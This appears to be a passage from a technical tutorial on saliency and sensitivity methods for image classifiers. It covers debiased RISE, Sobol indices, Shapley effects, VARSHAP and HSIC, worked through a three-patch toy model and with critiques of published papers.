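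*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows this problem in real heatmaps. The RISE scores for one road sign ranged from 0.016 to 0.023, and those for another sign from 0.375 to 0.550. No single threshold could separate important pixels from irrelevant ones in both. Plotting software often hides the difference by stretching each map to fill the whole colour scale, so that its lowest score is blue and its highest red. The two signs would then look equally vivid, although the scores varied 25 times as much in the second. Stretching can also make irrelevant regions look important. At p = 0.1, for example, patch D would score 0.04 and be coloured 40% of the way up a scale that runs from C to A.

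The remedy from Hatakeyama and colleagues, "debiased RISE", reports Δ_i instead of R_i. It replaces the factor M_i/p in the weighted average with (M_i − p)/[p(1 − p)], which requires no further runs of the model. Irrelevant pixels now score zero, and negative scores mark regions that lower the output. In the photographs they show, the background's scores fall close to zero, and a necktie gets a negative score for the class "suit".

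They also infer that a pixel with a score near zero has almost no effect on the classification. Patch C is a counterexample, as it was for the Shapley value. Its effects cancel, so its debiased score at p = 1/2 is zero.

Both versions are called RISE. In the xaitk-saliency library, the complete RISE tool, *RISEStack*, debiases by default, but the separate scoring component, *RISEScoring*, has a default debiasing probability of 0. The scale of the original score also varies. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a black-box comparison for methods that use the network's internals, and its formula omits the division by p. With p = 1/2, this halves every score but does not change the ranking.

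### What smooth, overlapping masks change

The derivation assumed independent on-off switches, which is true of the 49 cells of the small grid but not of the pixels of the enlarged mask. Neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together, and many are only partly dimmed, so a mask no longer corresponds to a definite set of visible pixels. Step 5 also departs from the definition, because it weights every mask by the pixel's brightness in it instead of selecting only the masks in which the pixel is fully visible.

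For these masks the score of a pixel, given enough samples, is

E[output] + Cov(output, M_pixel)/p.

The covariance is positive when the output tends to be higher in masks that show the pixel more brightly. With independent on-off switches it equals p(1 − p) × Δ_i, which gives the earlier formula again. With smooth masks, a pixel can have a positive covariance just because it is near something important. For example, a pixel that the model ignores might lie halfway between the centres of cells A and C, with a mask value that is the average of their two switches. Its RISE score is then the average of their scores, (1.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.9, well above the 0.6 that an ignored feature should get. Debiasing doesn't remove this excess, so the guarantee that irrelevant pixels score zero also depends on independent switches.

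The Banzhaf interpretation is therefore exact for separate patches with on-off masks, and approximate for the usual RISE heatmap. Debiasing never changes the order of the pixels, even with smooth masks and a small sample, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same constant. Any test that uses only the order, such as the deletion and insertion tests that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE, must therefore give the same result for the original and debiased heatmaps if both use the same masks.

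A finer grid would reduce spill between neighboring regions but multiply the number of possible masks, and RISE already converges slowly. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps in which background noise remains after thousands of runs, and report that the noise is worst when the objects in an image differ in size.

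## Sobol indices: a share of the output's variance

Patch C changes the output in every mask of the three-patch model, but its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both zero because the increases and decreases cancel. Variance is the average squared distance between the output and its mean, so positive and negative differences can't cancel. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide the output's variance among the features and their interactions.

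### Main effects and interactions

The division rests on the analysis of variance, or ANOVA, a technique that began in agriculture. Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, introduces it with invented yields for four varieties of potato and three fertilisers. The twelve yields average 123 kg. Yields with the third fertiliser average 19.4 kg more than that, and yields of the third variety average 17.6 kg less. If these two effects added up, the third variety with the third fertiliser would yield 124.8 kg, but it yields 111.9 kg. The difference of −12.9 kg is the interaction between them. Each yield is the sum of the overall average, a main effect of the fertiliser, a main effect of the variety and an interaction.

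The same procedure works for any function f of independent inputs X_1 to X_d, provided that its variance is finite. Each set S of inputs gets a component

f_S = E[f(X) | X_S] − Σ f_T, summed over every smaller set T inside S,

where the component of the empty set is the overall average. All the components together add up to f.

In the three-patch model with p = 1/2, the average is 0.6. Patch A's component is 0.6 when A is visible and −0.6 when it is hidden. B's component is 0.5 when B is visible and −0.5 when it is hidden. C has no main effect. The interaction between B and C is 0.5 when both are visible or both are hidden, and −0.5 when only one is visible. For the full image, the average and the components add up to 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.2.

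The ANOVA components and the pieces m(S) that the Shapley value divides both add up to the output, but the ANOVA components are measured relative to the average over all masks and the pieces m(S) relative to the fully hidden image. This is why m({C}) is −1 but C's main effect is zero.

### Why the variances add up

The variance of a sum normally includes covariances between its terms. Here they are all zero. A component averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others. Two different components always differ in at least one input, on which only one of them depends. Since the inputs are independent, averaging the product of the two components over that input gives zero. Therefore

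Var(f) = Σ Var(f_S), summed over all non-empty sets S.

If the twelve potato plots are equally likely, the yields have a variance of 405.4. The fertiliser accounts for 195.4 of it (48%), the variety for 129.3 (32%) and the interaction between the two for 80.7 (20%). In the three-patch model the variance is 0.86, of which A accounts for 0.36, B for 0.25 and the interaction between B and C for 0.25.

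When inputs are correlated, the covariances return. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that Sobol indices can then no longer be interpreted as shares of the output's variance. Random masks avoid this problem because the investigator draws each patch's on/off switch independently, even when neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike.

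### First-order and total indices

The first-order Sobol index of feature i is the share of the variance that its main effect explains:

S_i = Var(E[f | X_i]) / Var(f).

The total index adds every interaction that involves the feature. It equals the average variance that remains when all the other features are fixed, again as a share:

T_i = E[Var(f | all features except i)] / Var(f).

| Patch | First-order index | Total index |
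|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36/0.86 = 0.42 | 0.36/0.86 = 0.42 |
| B | 0.25/0.86 = 0.29 | 0.50/0.86 = 0.58 |
| C | 0 | 0.25/0.86 = 0.29 |

By total index B overtakes A, and C is no longer zero. The reason is easiest to see with on-off masks, where both indices depend only on a feature's marginal contributions. If each feature is visible with probability p, then

S_i = p(1 − p) × (mean marginal contribution)² / Var(f),

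T_i = p(1 − p) × mean of (marginal contribution)² / Var(f).

The means are taken over random masks of the other features. The first-order index ranks features by the absolute value of Δ_i, the average that also determines the RISE ranking. C's four marginal contributions are −1, −1, 1 and 1. Their mean is zero, so the first-order index doesn't detect C's effect, and neither does RISE. The mean of their squares is 1, so C's total index is above zero. A total index is zero only if the feature changes the output in none of the masks that can occur. C's total index therefore shows that the model uses C, which we couldn't tell from its Shapley value.

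According to Owen, a large first-order index shows that an input is important, and a small total index shows that it is unimportant, so engineers can fix it at a typical value. In his example, a model of flood costs at a river dyke, the river's largest annual flow has an index of 0.48 and the length of the river stretch has one below a millionth. (These must be total indices, because the eight inputs' indices add up to about 1.18 and first-order indices cannot add up to more than 1.) A small first-order index does not justify fixing an input. C's first-order index is zero, but if C were fixed as hidden, the model would no longer respond to B at all.

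Larger sets have Sobol indices too. The index of a set S is Var(f_S)/Var(f), and these indices add up to 1 over all non-empty sets. Fel and colleagues print a formula for the index that subtracts the variance each smaller subset explains from the variance the whole set explains. This is correct for pairs, but with three features it subtracts the main effects several times, because the variance that A and B explain together already includes what A explains alone. For the set of all three patches, the formula gives (0.86 − 1.47 − 0.61)/0.86 = −1.42, which makes no sense as a share. The right calculation subtracts the variances of the smaller components and gives 0.86 − 0.36 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, since the model has no three-way interaction. The error doesn't affect the heatmaps, because they use only first-order and total indices.

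### Estimating the indices for an image

Fel and colleagues produce a heatmap in four steps:

1. Divide the image into an 11 by 11 grid, which gives d = 121 patches, and draw two lists of N masks. Each mask gives every patch a value between 0 and 1. The values come from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible masks more evenly than ordinary random numbers do.
2. For each patch, copy the first list and replace that patch's values with those from the second list. This makes 121 hybrid lists.
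3. Apply every mask to the image and run the model. A value of 1 leaves a patch unchanged, 0 replaces it with a baseline such as black, and values in between blend the two. There are d + 2 lists, so the method needs N(d + 2) model runs. With N = 32 this is 32 × 123 = 3,936.
4. Calculate each patch's total index from the differences between the outputs, and enlarge the 121 scores to the size of the image.

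The last step uses a formula by the statistician Michiel Jansen. The total index is half the mean squared difference between the outputs of the first list and those of the patch's hybrid list, divided by the variance of the first list's outputs. This works because a mask and its hybrid differ only in the patch of interest, and half the mean squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity is that quantity's variance. With on-off masks, for example, the two masks differ in patch C half the time, and the squared difference in output is then 1. The mean squared difference is therefore 0.5, and half of that is 0.25, which is C's part of the variance.

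The first-order index compares the hybrid list with the second list instead. Paired masks from these lists share only the patch of interest, so half the mean squared difference between their outputs is the variance that the patch doesn't explain on its own. Subtracting this from the total variance gives the patch's main effect.

The masks also have sharper boundaries than those of RISE. Fel and colleagues enlarge them without blending neighbouring cells, so each pixel belongs to one patch, and a patch that doesn't affect the model's output has a total index of exactly zero. They smooth only the final scores, when enlarging them for display.

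To see how many runs the method needs, they computed maps for 500 photographs with up to 10,000 runs, this time on a 7 by 7 grid, and compared the patch rankings from shorter runs with the final ones. After 1,000 runs, the rank correlation was 0.8 for total Sobol indices and 0.65 for RISE. After 7,000, it was 0.97 and 0.73. They compared each method with its own final map, so the experiment measures stability and doesn't show which map describes the network better. RISE's correlation of only 0.73 after 7,000 runs also suggests that its maps had not settled even at 10,000.

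Total indices did better than first-order indices on a deletion test with four image classifiers. Fel and colleagues take this as evidence that interactions matter, but sampling noise may explain part of the gap. When a patch has little effect, the squared differences used to compute its total index are all small, so the error is small too. But its first-order index is a small difference between two large estimates, each based on 32 masks, so the error can be large enough to make the index negative. A comparison with many more masks would show how much of the gap remains.

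Fel and colleagues also describe the first-order index as an approximation to occlusion, since both measure the effect of one region at a time, but the resemblance is loose. Occlusion hides one patch while the others stay visible, whereas the first-order index averages over masks of the other patches. For example, hiding C in the full three-patch image lowers the output by 1, although C's first-order index is zero.

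### The masks affect the ranking

The definition of a Sobol index doesn't say how the inputs vary, so the result depends on the distribution of the masks. The total indices of the three patches change a good deal with it. For the last row, the formula 1.2A + C(2B − 1) also has to hold for partly dimmed patches:

| Masks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off, p = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| On-off, p = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
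| On-off, p = 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

With real-valued masks, A ranks first again. Most patches are only partly dimmed, which shrinks the interaction more than the main effects because the interaction depends on the product of two departures from the average. Its share of the variance falls from 29% to 12%. A neural network may not respond in proportion to dimming, so in practice the interaction's share could rise or fall. Either way, two programs that both report "total Sobol indices" can rank patches differently if one dims patches and the other switches them off.

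A word can't be partly present, so a mask on text must either keep each word or delete it. Fel and colleagues keep a word if its mask value is above 0.5, which deletes half of a film review on average and often removes the words that express the opinion. For one language model, their scores did better on a word-deletion test when they lowered the threshold to 0.05, which deleted only about one word in twenty.

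### The missing sign

Squaring prevents effects from cancelling, but it also discards their direction. If hiding a cat raises a classifier's output for "dog", the cat can get as large a Sobol index as the dog. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed variant, which hides each patch once in the otherwise complete image and multiplies the patch's total index by −1 if the output rises. This adds one run of the classifier per patch and one for the full image.

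They recommend the signed version for photographs with several kinds of object, where the largest variance may come from an object other than the one in question. For photographs of a single object, they prefer the unsigned version, which did better in their deletion tests.

The sign and size of a signed score come from different experiments. With N = 32, the size is estimated from 64 partly hidden images, while the sign comes from hiding the patch once in the full image. Patch C's score of +0.29 is positive because hiding C in the full image lowers the output, even though C's presence lowers the output in half of the masks. The positive sign is therefore correct for the full photograph but doesn't describe C's usual effect.

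### Shapley effects

When features interact, first-order indices add up to less than 1 because they leave the interactions out, and total indices add up to more than 1 because they count each interaction once for every feature involved. In the three-patch model, the two sums are 0.71 and 1.29. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) argues that sums that differ from 1 can make it hard to judge whether one input is more important than another.

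The excess over 1 is still useful because it reflects how much the features interact. Owen shows that the total indices add up to the average number of features per component, with each component weighted by its share of the variance. For a function of 500 inputs, he reports an estimate of about 1.005, so the function is almost a sum of the inputs' separate effects.

Shapley's rule can divide the variance without gaps or double counting. Owen proposed this in 2014, and Song, Nelson and Staum named the results Shapley effects in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016). The value of a set is now the variance it explains,

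v(S) = Var(E[f | X_S]),

which is zero for the empty set and Var(f) for the full set. For independent inputs, v(S) is the sum of Var(f_T) over every non-empty set T inside S. The pieces m(T) of this game are therefore the variances of the ANOVA components, and the Shapley value splits each piece equally among its members:

φ_i = Σ Var(f_S)/|S|, summed over every set S that contains i.

The first-order index counts only a feature's main effect, while the total index also counts, in full, every interaction that involves the feature. Variances can't be negative, so the Shapley effect, as a share of Var(f), must lie between the two. Owen and Prieur (2016) derive these bounds from the same formula in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*.

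The Shapley effects of the three patches are 0.36, 0.375 and 0.125, or about 42%, 44% and 15% of the variance. The Shapley values of the prediction were 1.2, 1 and 0. The same rule for dividing credit therefore ranks A first for the prediction but B first for the variance.

The measures differ more when a function has a three-way interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues give the example x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, with independent, normally distributed inputs that have mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the five terms is an ANOVA component with variance 1. Of the total variance of 5, the first input gets 1 under its first-order index, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 under its Shapley effect and 3 under its total index. They call these the pure, partial and full effects, because the measures include none, part or all of the input's interactions.

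Calculating Shapley effects exactly involves every set of inputs, so the amount of computation grows much faster than for Sobol indices. Song, Nelson and Staum therefore estimate them from random samples. Owen points out that Sobol indices are easier to compute and already provide bounds on the Shapley effects. If an input's first-order and total indices are close, its Shapley effect can add little information. Shapley effects remain defined for correlated inputs, but they then combine the effects of interaction and dependence, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes.

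### VARSHAP

In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) apply Shapley's rule to variance to explain one prediction from the features' actual values. They object that SHAP usually replaces hidden features with values from the whole dataset. A change in the model's behaviour for one group of patients can then alter the explanation for a patient in a quite different group, even if the model behaves as before near that patient.

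VARSHAP replaces a hidden feature with its own value plus random noise. The noise has a normal distribution, and its variance is a chosen fraction or multiple of the feature's variance in the training data. For an input x, the value of a set is

v(S) = Var(f(x_S, x_rest + noise)),

the variance that remains when the features in S keep their exact values. This falls to zero when every feature is fixed, so the scores add up to minus the variance with noise on every feature. An important feature usually has a large negative score. In a linear model with independent noise, for instance, a feature with coefficient w scores −w² times the variance of its noise.

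Gajewski and colleagues justify variance with axioms. They require that adding a constant to every output leaves v unchanged, so v must depend on deviations from the mean. They then look for a function of the deviation that is zero at zero, treats positive and negative deviations alike, and adds up over independent sources. The only continuous function that meets these conditions is the square, up to a scaling factor. The proof is sound, but it is a weaker argument against ordinary SHAP than it might seem. Adding a constant doesn't change SHAP scores either, because the constant cancels in the marginal contributions. The axioms exclude SHAP because it keeps the direction of a deviation, which a rejected loan applicant may care about.

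A better reason to combine variance with local noise is that the variance of a linear model's output still reflects each feature's influence when the noise is symmetric around x. The average output stays the same whichever features the noise affects, so ordinary Shapley values with this removal rule would all be zero.

The sign of a VARSHAP score shows whether knowing a patch's state increases or decreases the output's variance on average, not whether the patch raises or lowers the output. Suppose fair coin tosses replace the normal noise, so that the rule can run on the full three-patch image. Fixing C as visible raises the variance from 0.86 to 1.36, because B then always decides between adding 1 and subtracting 1. Averaged over all orders, the scores are −0.36 for A, −0.625 for B and +0.125 for C, so knowing that C is visible makes the output harder to predict on average.

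Gajewski and colleagues tested their objection to SHAP with three invented groups of patients. In one dataset, the outcome for everyone was X_1 + 0.2X_2. In a second, one group followed X_1 − 0.05X_1X_2 instead. They then explained the prediction for a patient at the centre of a group whose formula stayed the same. SHAP's score for X_2 changed from positive to negative. The scores stayed much steadier with VARSHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for inputs near the one under study. The result was similar when they used the formulas themselves as the model instead of a neural network, so training errors were not the cause.

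This confirms that SHAP depends on distant data, but that is a fault only if the user wants a local explanation. SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average, and the average had changed. Someone who wants to know which measurements the model is sensitive to for this patient has good reason to prefer VARSHAP or LIME. A second test, in which the outcome was |X_1 + X_2|, favours VARSHAP over LIME. Near the kink in this function, LIME gave a substantial score to a third feature that had no effect, while SHAP and VARSHAP gave it almost none.

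The wider comparison is less decisive. Gajewski and colleagues ranked eight configurations of the three methods on data about handwritten digits, wine and Parkinson's disease. The best two versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, and KernelSHAP with replacement values from the data had 3.74. Much of VARSHAP's lead comes from measures of how concise the explanations are and how little they change when the input changes slightly. KernelSHAP came first on three measures of faithfulness, although the text of *VARSHAP* reports that the new method led on one of them. On variants of those three measures labelled "black", presumably after the replacement colour, KernelSHAP came last or second-last and versions of LIME came first.

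## HSIC: statistical dependence between a feature and the output

RISE and the first-order Sobol index don't detect patch C, because its switch changes the individual outputs but not their mean. With C hidden, the three-patch model outputs 0 in half of the masks and 1.2 in the other half. With C visible, it outputs −1, 0.2, 1 and 2.2 equally often. Anyone who saw only the output could tell whether C was visible, so C's switch and the output are statistically dependent.

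In *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, Da Veiga (2013) defines a family of scores that measure a feature's importance by how much fixing it changes the distribution of the output. Each score is the average distance between the output's distribution when the feature is fixed and its overall distribution. If the distance is the squared difference between the two means, the score is the first-order Sobol index before division by the output's variance. Other distances compare the whole distributions, as HSIC does with kernels. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced HSIC in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* as a general measure of dependence between two variables.

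### Kernels and the definition

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. For a switch, the simplest is the equality kernel k(m, m'), which is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 if they differ. For outputs, the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel

l(y, y') = exp(−(y − y')² / 2σ²).

The kernel equals 1 for identical outputs and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. The width σ, also called the bandwidth, sets how far apart two outputs must be to count as different.

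Let M be a patch's switch and Y the output for a random mask, and let M' and Y' come from a second, independent mask. Then

HSIC(M, Y) = E[k(M, M') l(Y, Y')] + E[k(M, M')] E[l(Y, Y')] − 2E[E'[k(M, M')] E'[l(Y, Y')]],

where E' averages over the second mask only. The first term is large when masks that agree on the patch also tend to give similar outputs. The other terms remove the similarity that would occur even if the switch and the output were unrelated. The name comes from an equivalent definition: HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of an operator that collects the covariances between functions of M and functions of Y.

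If the switch and the output are independent, HSIC is zero for any choice of kernels. Zero HSIC implies independence only if the kernels can distinguish any two different distributions. Da Veiga states this condition as universality, which means that functions built from the kernel can approximate any continuous function. The Gaussian kernel is universal, but the linear kernel yy' is not, because it detects only differences in the mean.

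### HSIC for a single switch

For on-off masks with p = 1/2, the definition becomes much simpler. Write Y_1 for the output with patch i visible and Y_0 for the output with it hidden. The squared kernel distance between their distributions, known as the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

D_i² = E[l(Y_1, Y_1')] + E[l(Y_0, Y_0')] − 2E[l(Y_1, Y_0)].

Two random masks agree on the patch half of the time, so E[k] is 1/2 whatever the state of the first mask. The definition then reduces to E[k × l] − E[l]/2. Both visible and both hidden are cases with probability 1/4 each, and the remaining probability of 1/2 belongs to masks that disagree. Inserting these gives

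HSIC(M_i, Y) = D_i²/8.

For other keep probabilities the factor is 2p²(1 − p)², which is still the same for every patch.

With a linear output kernel, D_i² is the squared difference between the two means, Δ_i². HSIC then ranks features as the first-order Sobol index does, and C scores zero. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the scores are about 0.050 for A, 0.031 for B and 0.012 for C. The order is the same, but C no longer appears to be a patch the model ignores.

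The width affects the result:

| Output kernel | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, width 0.1 | 0.085 | 0.031 | 0.085 |
| Gaussian, width 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Gaussian, width 1 | 0.050 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| Gaussian, width 2 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| Linear | 0.180 | 0.125 | 0 |

With a wide kernel, HSIC depends mostly on the mean outputs, so C's score shrinks. With a very narrow kernel, any two different outputs count as completely dissimilar. C then ties with A, because no output that occurs with C visible also occurs with C hidden. B comes last, because the outputs 0 and 1.2 occur both with B visible and with B hidden.

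Researchers usually set the width to the median distance between pairs of sampled values, a rule called the median heuristic. For the eight outputs of the three-patch model, that distance is 1. Novello and colleagues describe their width as the median of the output itself. Taken literally, this means that adding a constant to every raw score could change the heatmap, even though the distances between outputs would stay the same.

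### The exclusive-or

Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two patches is visible and 0 otherwise (an exclusive-or). At p = 1/2, the output is 1 in half of the masks with the first patch visible and in half of those with it hidden. The patch's visibility is therefore independent of the output, so its HSIC is zero for any kernel, and the same holds for the second patch. Yet hiding or revealing either patch changes the output in every mask, so both total Sobol indices are 1.

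A zero HSIC therefore means that a patch's switch, taken alone, carries no information about the output, though the model may still use the patch. C has an HSIC above zero because its interaction with B raises the variance of the output from 0.36 to 1.36. In the exclusive-or, a patch's effects cancel in the whole output distribution as well as in the mean, but the cancellation is exact only at p = 1/2. At p = 0.4, the output is 1 in 60% of masks with the first patch visible and 40% of those with it hidden, so HSIC with a Gaussian kernel is above zero.

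This may explain why publications disagree about HSIC and interactions. *New improvements in the use of dependence measures for sensitivity analysis* (2014) reports that, in numerical tests, dependence measures reacted more strongly to an interaction term than Sobol indices did. *Sensitivity Analyses of a Multi-Physics Long-Term Clogging Model For Steam Generators* (2024) describes HSIC as insensitive to interactions. An interaction can raise a feature's HSIC, as it does for C, but only if the output's distribution changes with that feature's value when the other features vary freely. Even then, the score doesn't show which other feature is involved.

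Da Veiga tested several measures on a standard function of three inputs, in which the third acts only through an interaction. The third input's first-order Sobol index was close to zero, but HSIC and a related measure called distance correlation both detected it. He took this as a sign that distance correlation can detect any interaction effect. The exclusive-or is a counterexample, because each input on its own is independent of the output, so its distance correlation, like its HSIC, is zero. Earlier in the same work, he reports a warning that methods which test features one at a time miss those that matter only jointly. The remedy he describes selects the features with high individual scores and then tests the others together with that group. It fails on a pure exclusive-or because neither feature is selected in the first step.

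### Heatmaps from one list of masks

Novello and colleagues turn HSIC into an image explanation as follows:

1. Divide the image into a 7 by 7 grid and draw N on-off masks with p = 1/2. They use Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the masks more evenly than independent draws.
2. Black out the hidden patches and run the model once for each mask.
3. For each patch, fill an N by N table K with 1 where two masks agree on that patch and 0 where they don't. Fill a second table L with the Gaussian similarities between the N outputs.
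4. Centre both tables. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table.
5. Multiply the centred tables entry by entry, add up the products and divide by (N − 1)². The result is the patch's score.
6. Enlarge the 49 scores smoothly to the size of the image.

In matrix notation, steps 4 and 5 give tr(KHLH)/(N − 1)², where H is the identity matrix with 1/N subtracted from every entry and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Some versions divide by N², which doesn't change the ranking.

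Only K differs between patches, so the same N model runs can be used for all 49. Estimating total Sobol indices takes N(d + 2) runs, or 51N for this grid. Novello and colleagues report that HSIC took about 1.0 second per image with 764 masks and 1.7 seconds with 1,536 on one network, compared with 5.3 seconds for Sobol indices and 8.4 for RISE. On 100 photographs, they also compared each method's patch ranking with its own ranking after 13,000 runs, and HSIC's ranking stabilized fastest.

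HSIC needs fewer model runs than total Sobol indices, but much of that reduction comes from measuring something simpler. A total Sobol index measures how a patch acts in combination with all the others, whereas HSIC considers each patch's on-off switch separately. The first-order Sobol index would also need only one list of on-off masks, since it depends on Δ_i, which debiased RISE estimates for every patch from the same N runs. Unlike the first-order index, HSIC is also sensitive to changes in the output's distribution that leave the mean unchanged.

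The estimate can't be negative, so noise gives even an ignored patch a positive score. In the three-patch model with width 1, an ignored fourth patch would score about 0.2/(N − 1) on average with N independent random masks. With 17 masks, this is 0.013, slightly more than the true score of C. With 1,536, it is about 0.0001. *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, by Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, gives a test of whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. *New improvements in the use of dependence measures* recommends such tests particularly when there are few model runs or many inputs.

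### Scores for pairs of patches

HSIC can also measure how strongly the output depends on two switches together. To isolate the part that neither switch accounts for alone, Novello and colleagues replace the equality kernel with 1 + k_0, where k_0 is 1/2 if two masks agree on a patch and −1/2 if they disagree. For two patches they multiply the kernels, and the interaction score is

HSIC(M_i and M_j, Y) − HSIC(M_i, Y) − HSIC(M_j, Y).

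This works because the product (1 + k_0 for i)(1 + k_0 for j) expands into a constant, a term for each patch, and a joint term. The constant has no effect on HSIC, and the subtraction removes the two single-patch terms exactly. The joint term averages to zero over either switch, so it includes no part of either patch's separate score. For the exclusive-or with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the single scores are zero and the pair scores 0.049.

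In a photograph of a puma, the strongest single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2, while the pair of patches containing the left and right whiskers scored 9.2. In the other three photographs that Novello and colleagues show, the strongest single patch scored higher than the strongest pair, by 40.6 to 19.6 in a photograph of a snake. They chose the photographs for illustration and note that not every image shows significant interactions. HSIC with these kernels cannot exceed 0.25 for one patch, so the published scores are presumably multiplied by a constant.

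A high pair score alone doesn't show that the two regions affect the output only when the masks disturb both, which is how they interpret it. For example, a model might add 1 for each of two patches that is visible. Its output is 0 or 2 when the patches are both hidden or both visible, and 1 when only one is visible. The output's distribution therefore depends on whether the two switches agree, and a Gaussian kernel gives the pair a positive score, even though each patch adds 1 regardless of the other. The whiskers may work together in the network, but separate effects that add up could also have contributed to their score. Hiding each whisker patch in turn, and then both, would help settle the question for the full photograph.

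### Can the scores be read as shares?

A raw HSIC score has no natural scale. A common remedy, which the steam-generator study uses, is to divide it by the square root of HSIC(M_i, M_i) × HSIC(Y, Y). The result lies between 0 and 1, like a squared correlation. With equal keep probabilities, the divisor is the same for all patches, so their order doesn't change. The normalized scores still aren't shares of a total.

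Features can have shares of HSIC only if their contributions add up to a total. With ordinary kernels, adding a feature to a group can lower the group's HSIC. In the three-patch model, for example, multiplying plain equality kernels gives A and C together a score of 0.047, less than the 0.050 for A alone. In *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models*, Larsen and Alexanderian (2026) prove that suitably "augmented" Gaussian kernels prevent this, even for correlated inputs. They define a first-order index, HSIC(X_i, Y)/HSIC(X, Y), and a total index, which is 1 minus the same ratio for all the other inputs together. Both lie between 0 and 1. For a switch with p = 1/2, their construction turns the equality kernel into 1 + k_0.

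For independent features, Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, had already shown that such kernels split HSIC into one term for each set of features, much as ANOVA splits the variance. Dividing by the total gives shares that add up to 1. For the three patches, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, they are:

| Term | Share of variance | Share of HSIC |
|---|---|---|
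| A | 42% | 35% |
| B | 29% | 22% |
| C | 0% | 9% |
| A and B | 0% | 8% |
| A and C | 0% | 11% |
| B and C | 29% | 11% |
| A, B and C | 0% | 4% |

Each HSIC share is a share of the dependence measured with a particular pair of kernels. The shares sum to 1, but unlike shares of variance, they don't reflect the structure of the formula 1.2A + C(2B − 1). A interacts with neither B nor C, yet the pair A and C has a slightly larger share than B and C, which do interact. The reason is the same as for the simple sum of two patches. As Da Veiga explains, a kernel index measures effects on many transformations of the output at once, and effects that add in the model generally don't add after a transformation.

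The balance between single-feature and pair scores also depends on a convention, the scale of k_0. Doubling k_0 keeps the decomposition valid but multiplies single scores by 2 and pair scores by 4. The whisker pair would then score more than twice as high as the best single patch, instead of 12% higher. One argument for doubling k_0 is that, with a linear output kernel, it gives exactly the Sobol indices. This is a special case of a link between HSIC and Sobol indices in Da Veiga's paper. An extremely narrow, suitably scaled input kernel turns HSIC into an index based on the maximum mean discrepancy, and a linear output kernel turns that index into the Sobol index.

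Shapley's rule can also divide the interaction terms. Da Veiga's HSIC-Shapley effects for the three patches are 46%, 33% and 21%, compared with 42%, 44% and 15% for the Shapley effects of the variance. A now ranks first, because its large single term counts in full while the interaction between B and C has lost weight. *Kernel-based Global Sensitivity Analysis Obtained from a Single Data Set* (2022) estimates effects of this kind from one set of model runs. (KernelSHAP is unrelated, as Da Veiga points out, because the "kernel" in its name refers to the weights in its regression.)

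### Shares with many features

*Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (Larsen and Alexanderian, 2026) shows the shares becoming unreliable as the number of inputs grows. The test model sums independent inputs after dividing the first by 1, the second by 2, and so on, so their importance should fall steadily. With 5 or 15 inputs and kernel widths set by the median heuristic, the HSIC indices ranked the inputs correctly. With 50 inputs and 5,000 samples, every first-order index was tiny and the total indices were about the same for all inputs.

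Estimates of total HSIC indices are unstable because they multiply one kernel per input. With 49 patches and the kernel 1 + k_0, comparing a mask with itself gives 3/2 for every patch, and the product is about 425 million. The average over independent pairs of masks is 1. An estimate of the total HSIC from 1,536 masks would thus consist almost entirely of masks compared with themselves. Leaving out one patch would divide the estimate by 3/2, so every patch would get a total index of about 1/3, regardless of the model. Novello and colleagues mention that total HSIC indices brought them no significant advantage, and this instability may be part of the reason. Their heatmaps and pair scores avoid this problem because they multiply at most two kernels.

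Larsen and Alexanderian propose centring each input at zero and setting the squared width to the number of inputs times the input's mean squared size. Each factor then stays close to 1, so the product no longer grows enormously. In their tests, this restored stable rankings. For on-off switches, dividing k_0 by 49 would have a similar effect, reducing the score of a mask compared with itself to about 1.6. It would also reduce the weight of each pair by a further factor of 49 relative to a single patch, so the total would be more stable but would put much less emphasis on any particular interaction.

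### Other measures of dependence

HSIC is one of several measures that are zero only for independent variables. Another is mutual information, which counts how many bits of information one variable provides about another. In the three-patch model, it gives A and C one bit each and B half a bit. Emanuele Borgonovo's index, based on the total difference between two probability distributions, also gives A and C equal scores and B half as much. Neither measure changes if the outputs are converted with a reversible formula, for example from raw scores to probabilities. Da Veiga regards this as a major advantage over Sobol indices. The drawback is that the size of a feature's effect no longer matters. If A added 0.0012 instead of 1.2, it would still provide one bit. Both measures are also harder to estimate than HSIC for continuous outputs, because they require probability densities or their ratios,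 while HSIC needs only averages of kernels.

Distance correlation accounts for the size of output differences by using the ordinary distances between outputs, so there is no kernel width to choose. Its unnormalised form, the squared distance covariance, equals four times HSIC with a kernel built from those distances. The squared distance covariances for A, B and C are in the ratio 11:7:3, so this measure also detects C.

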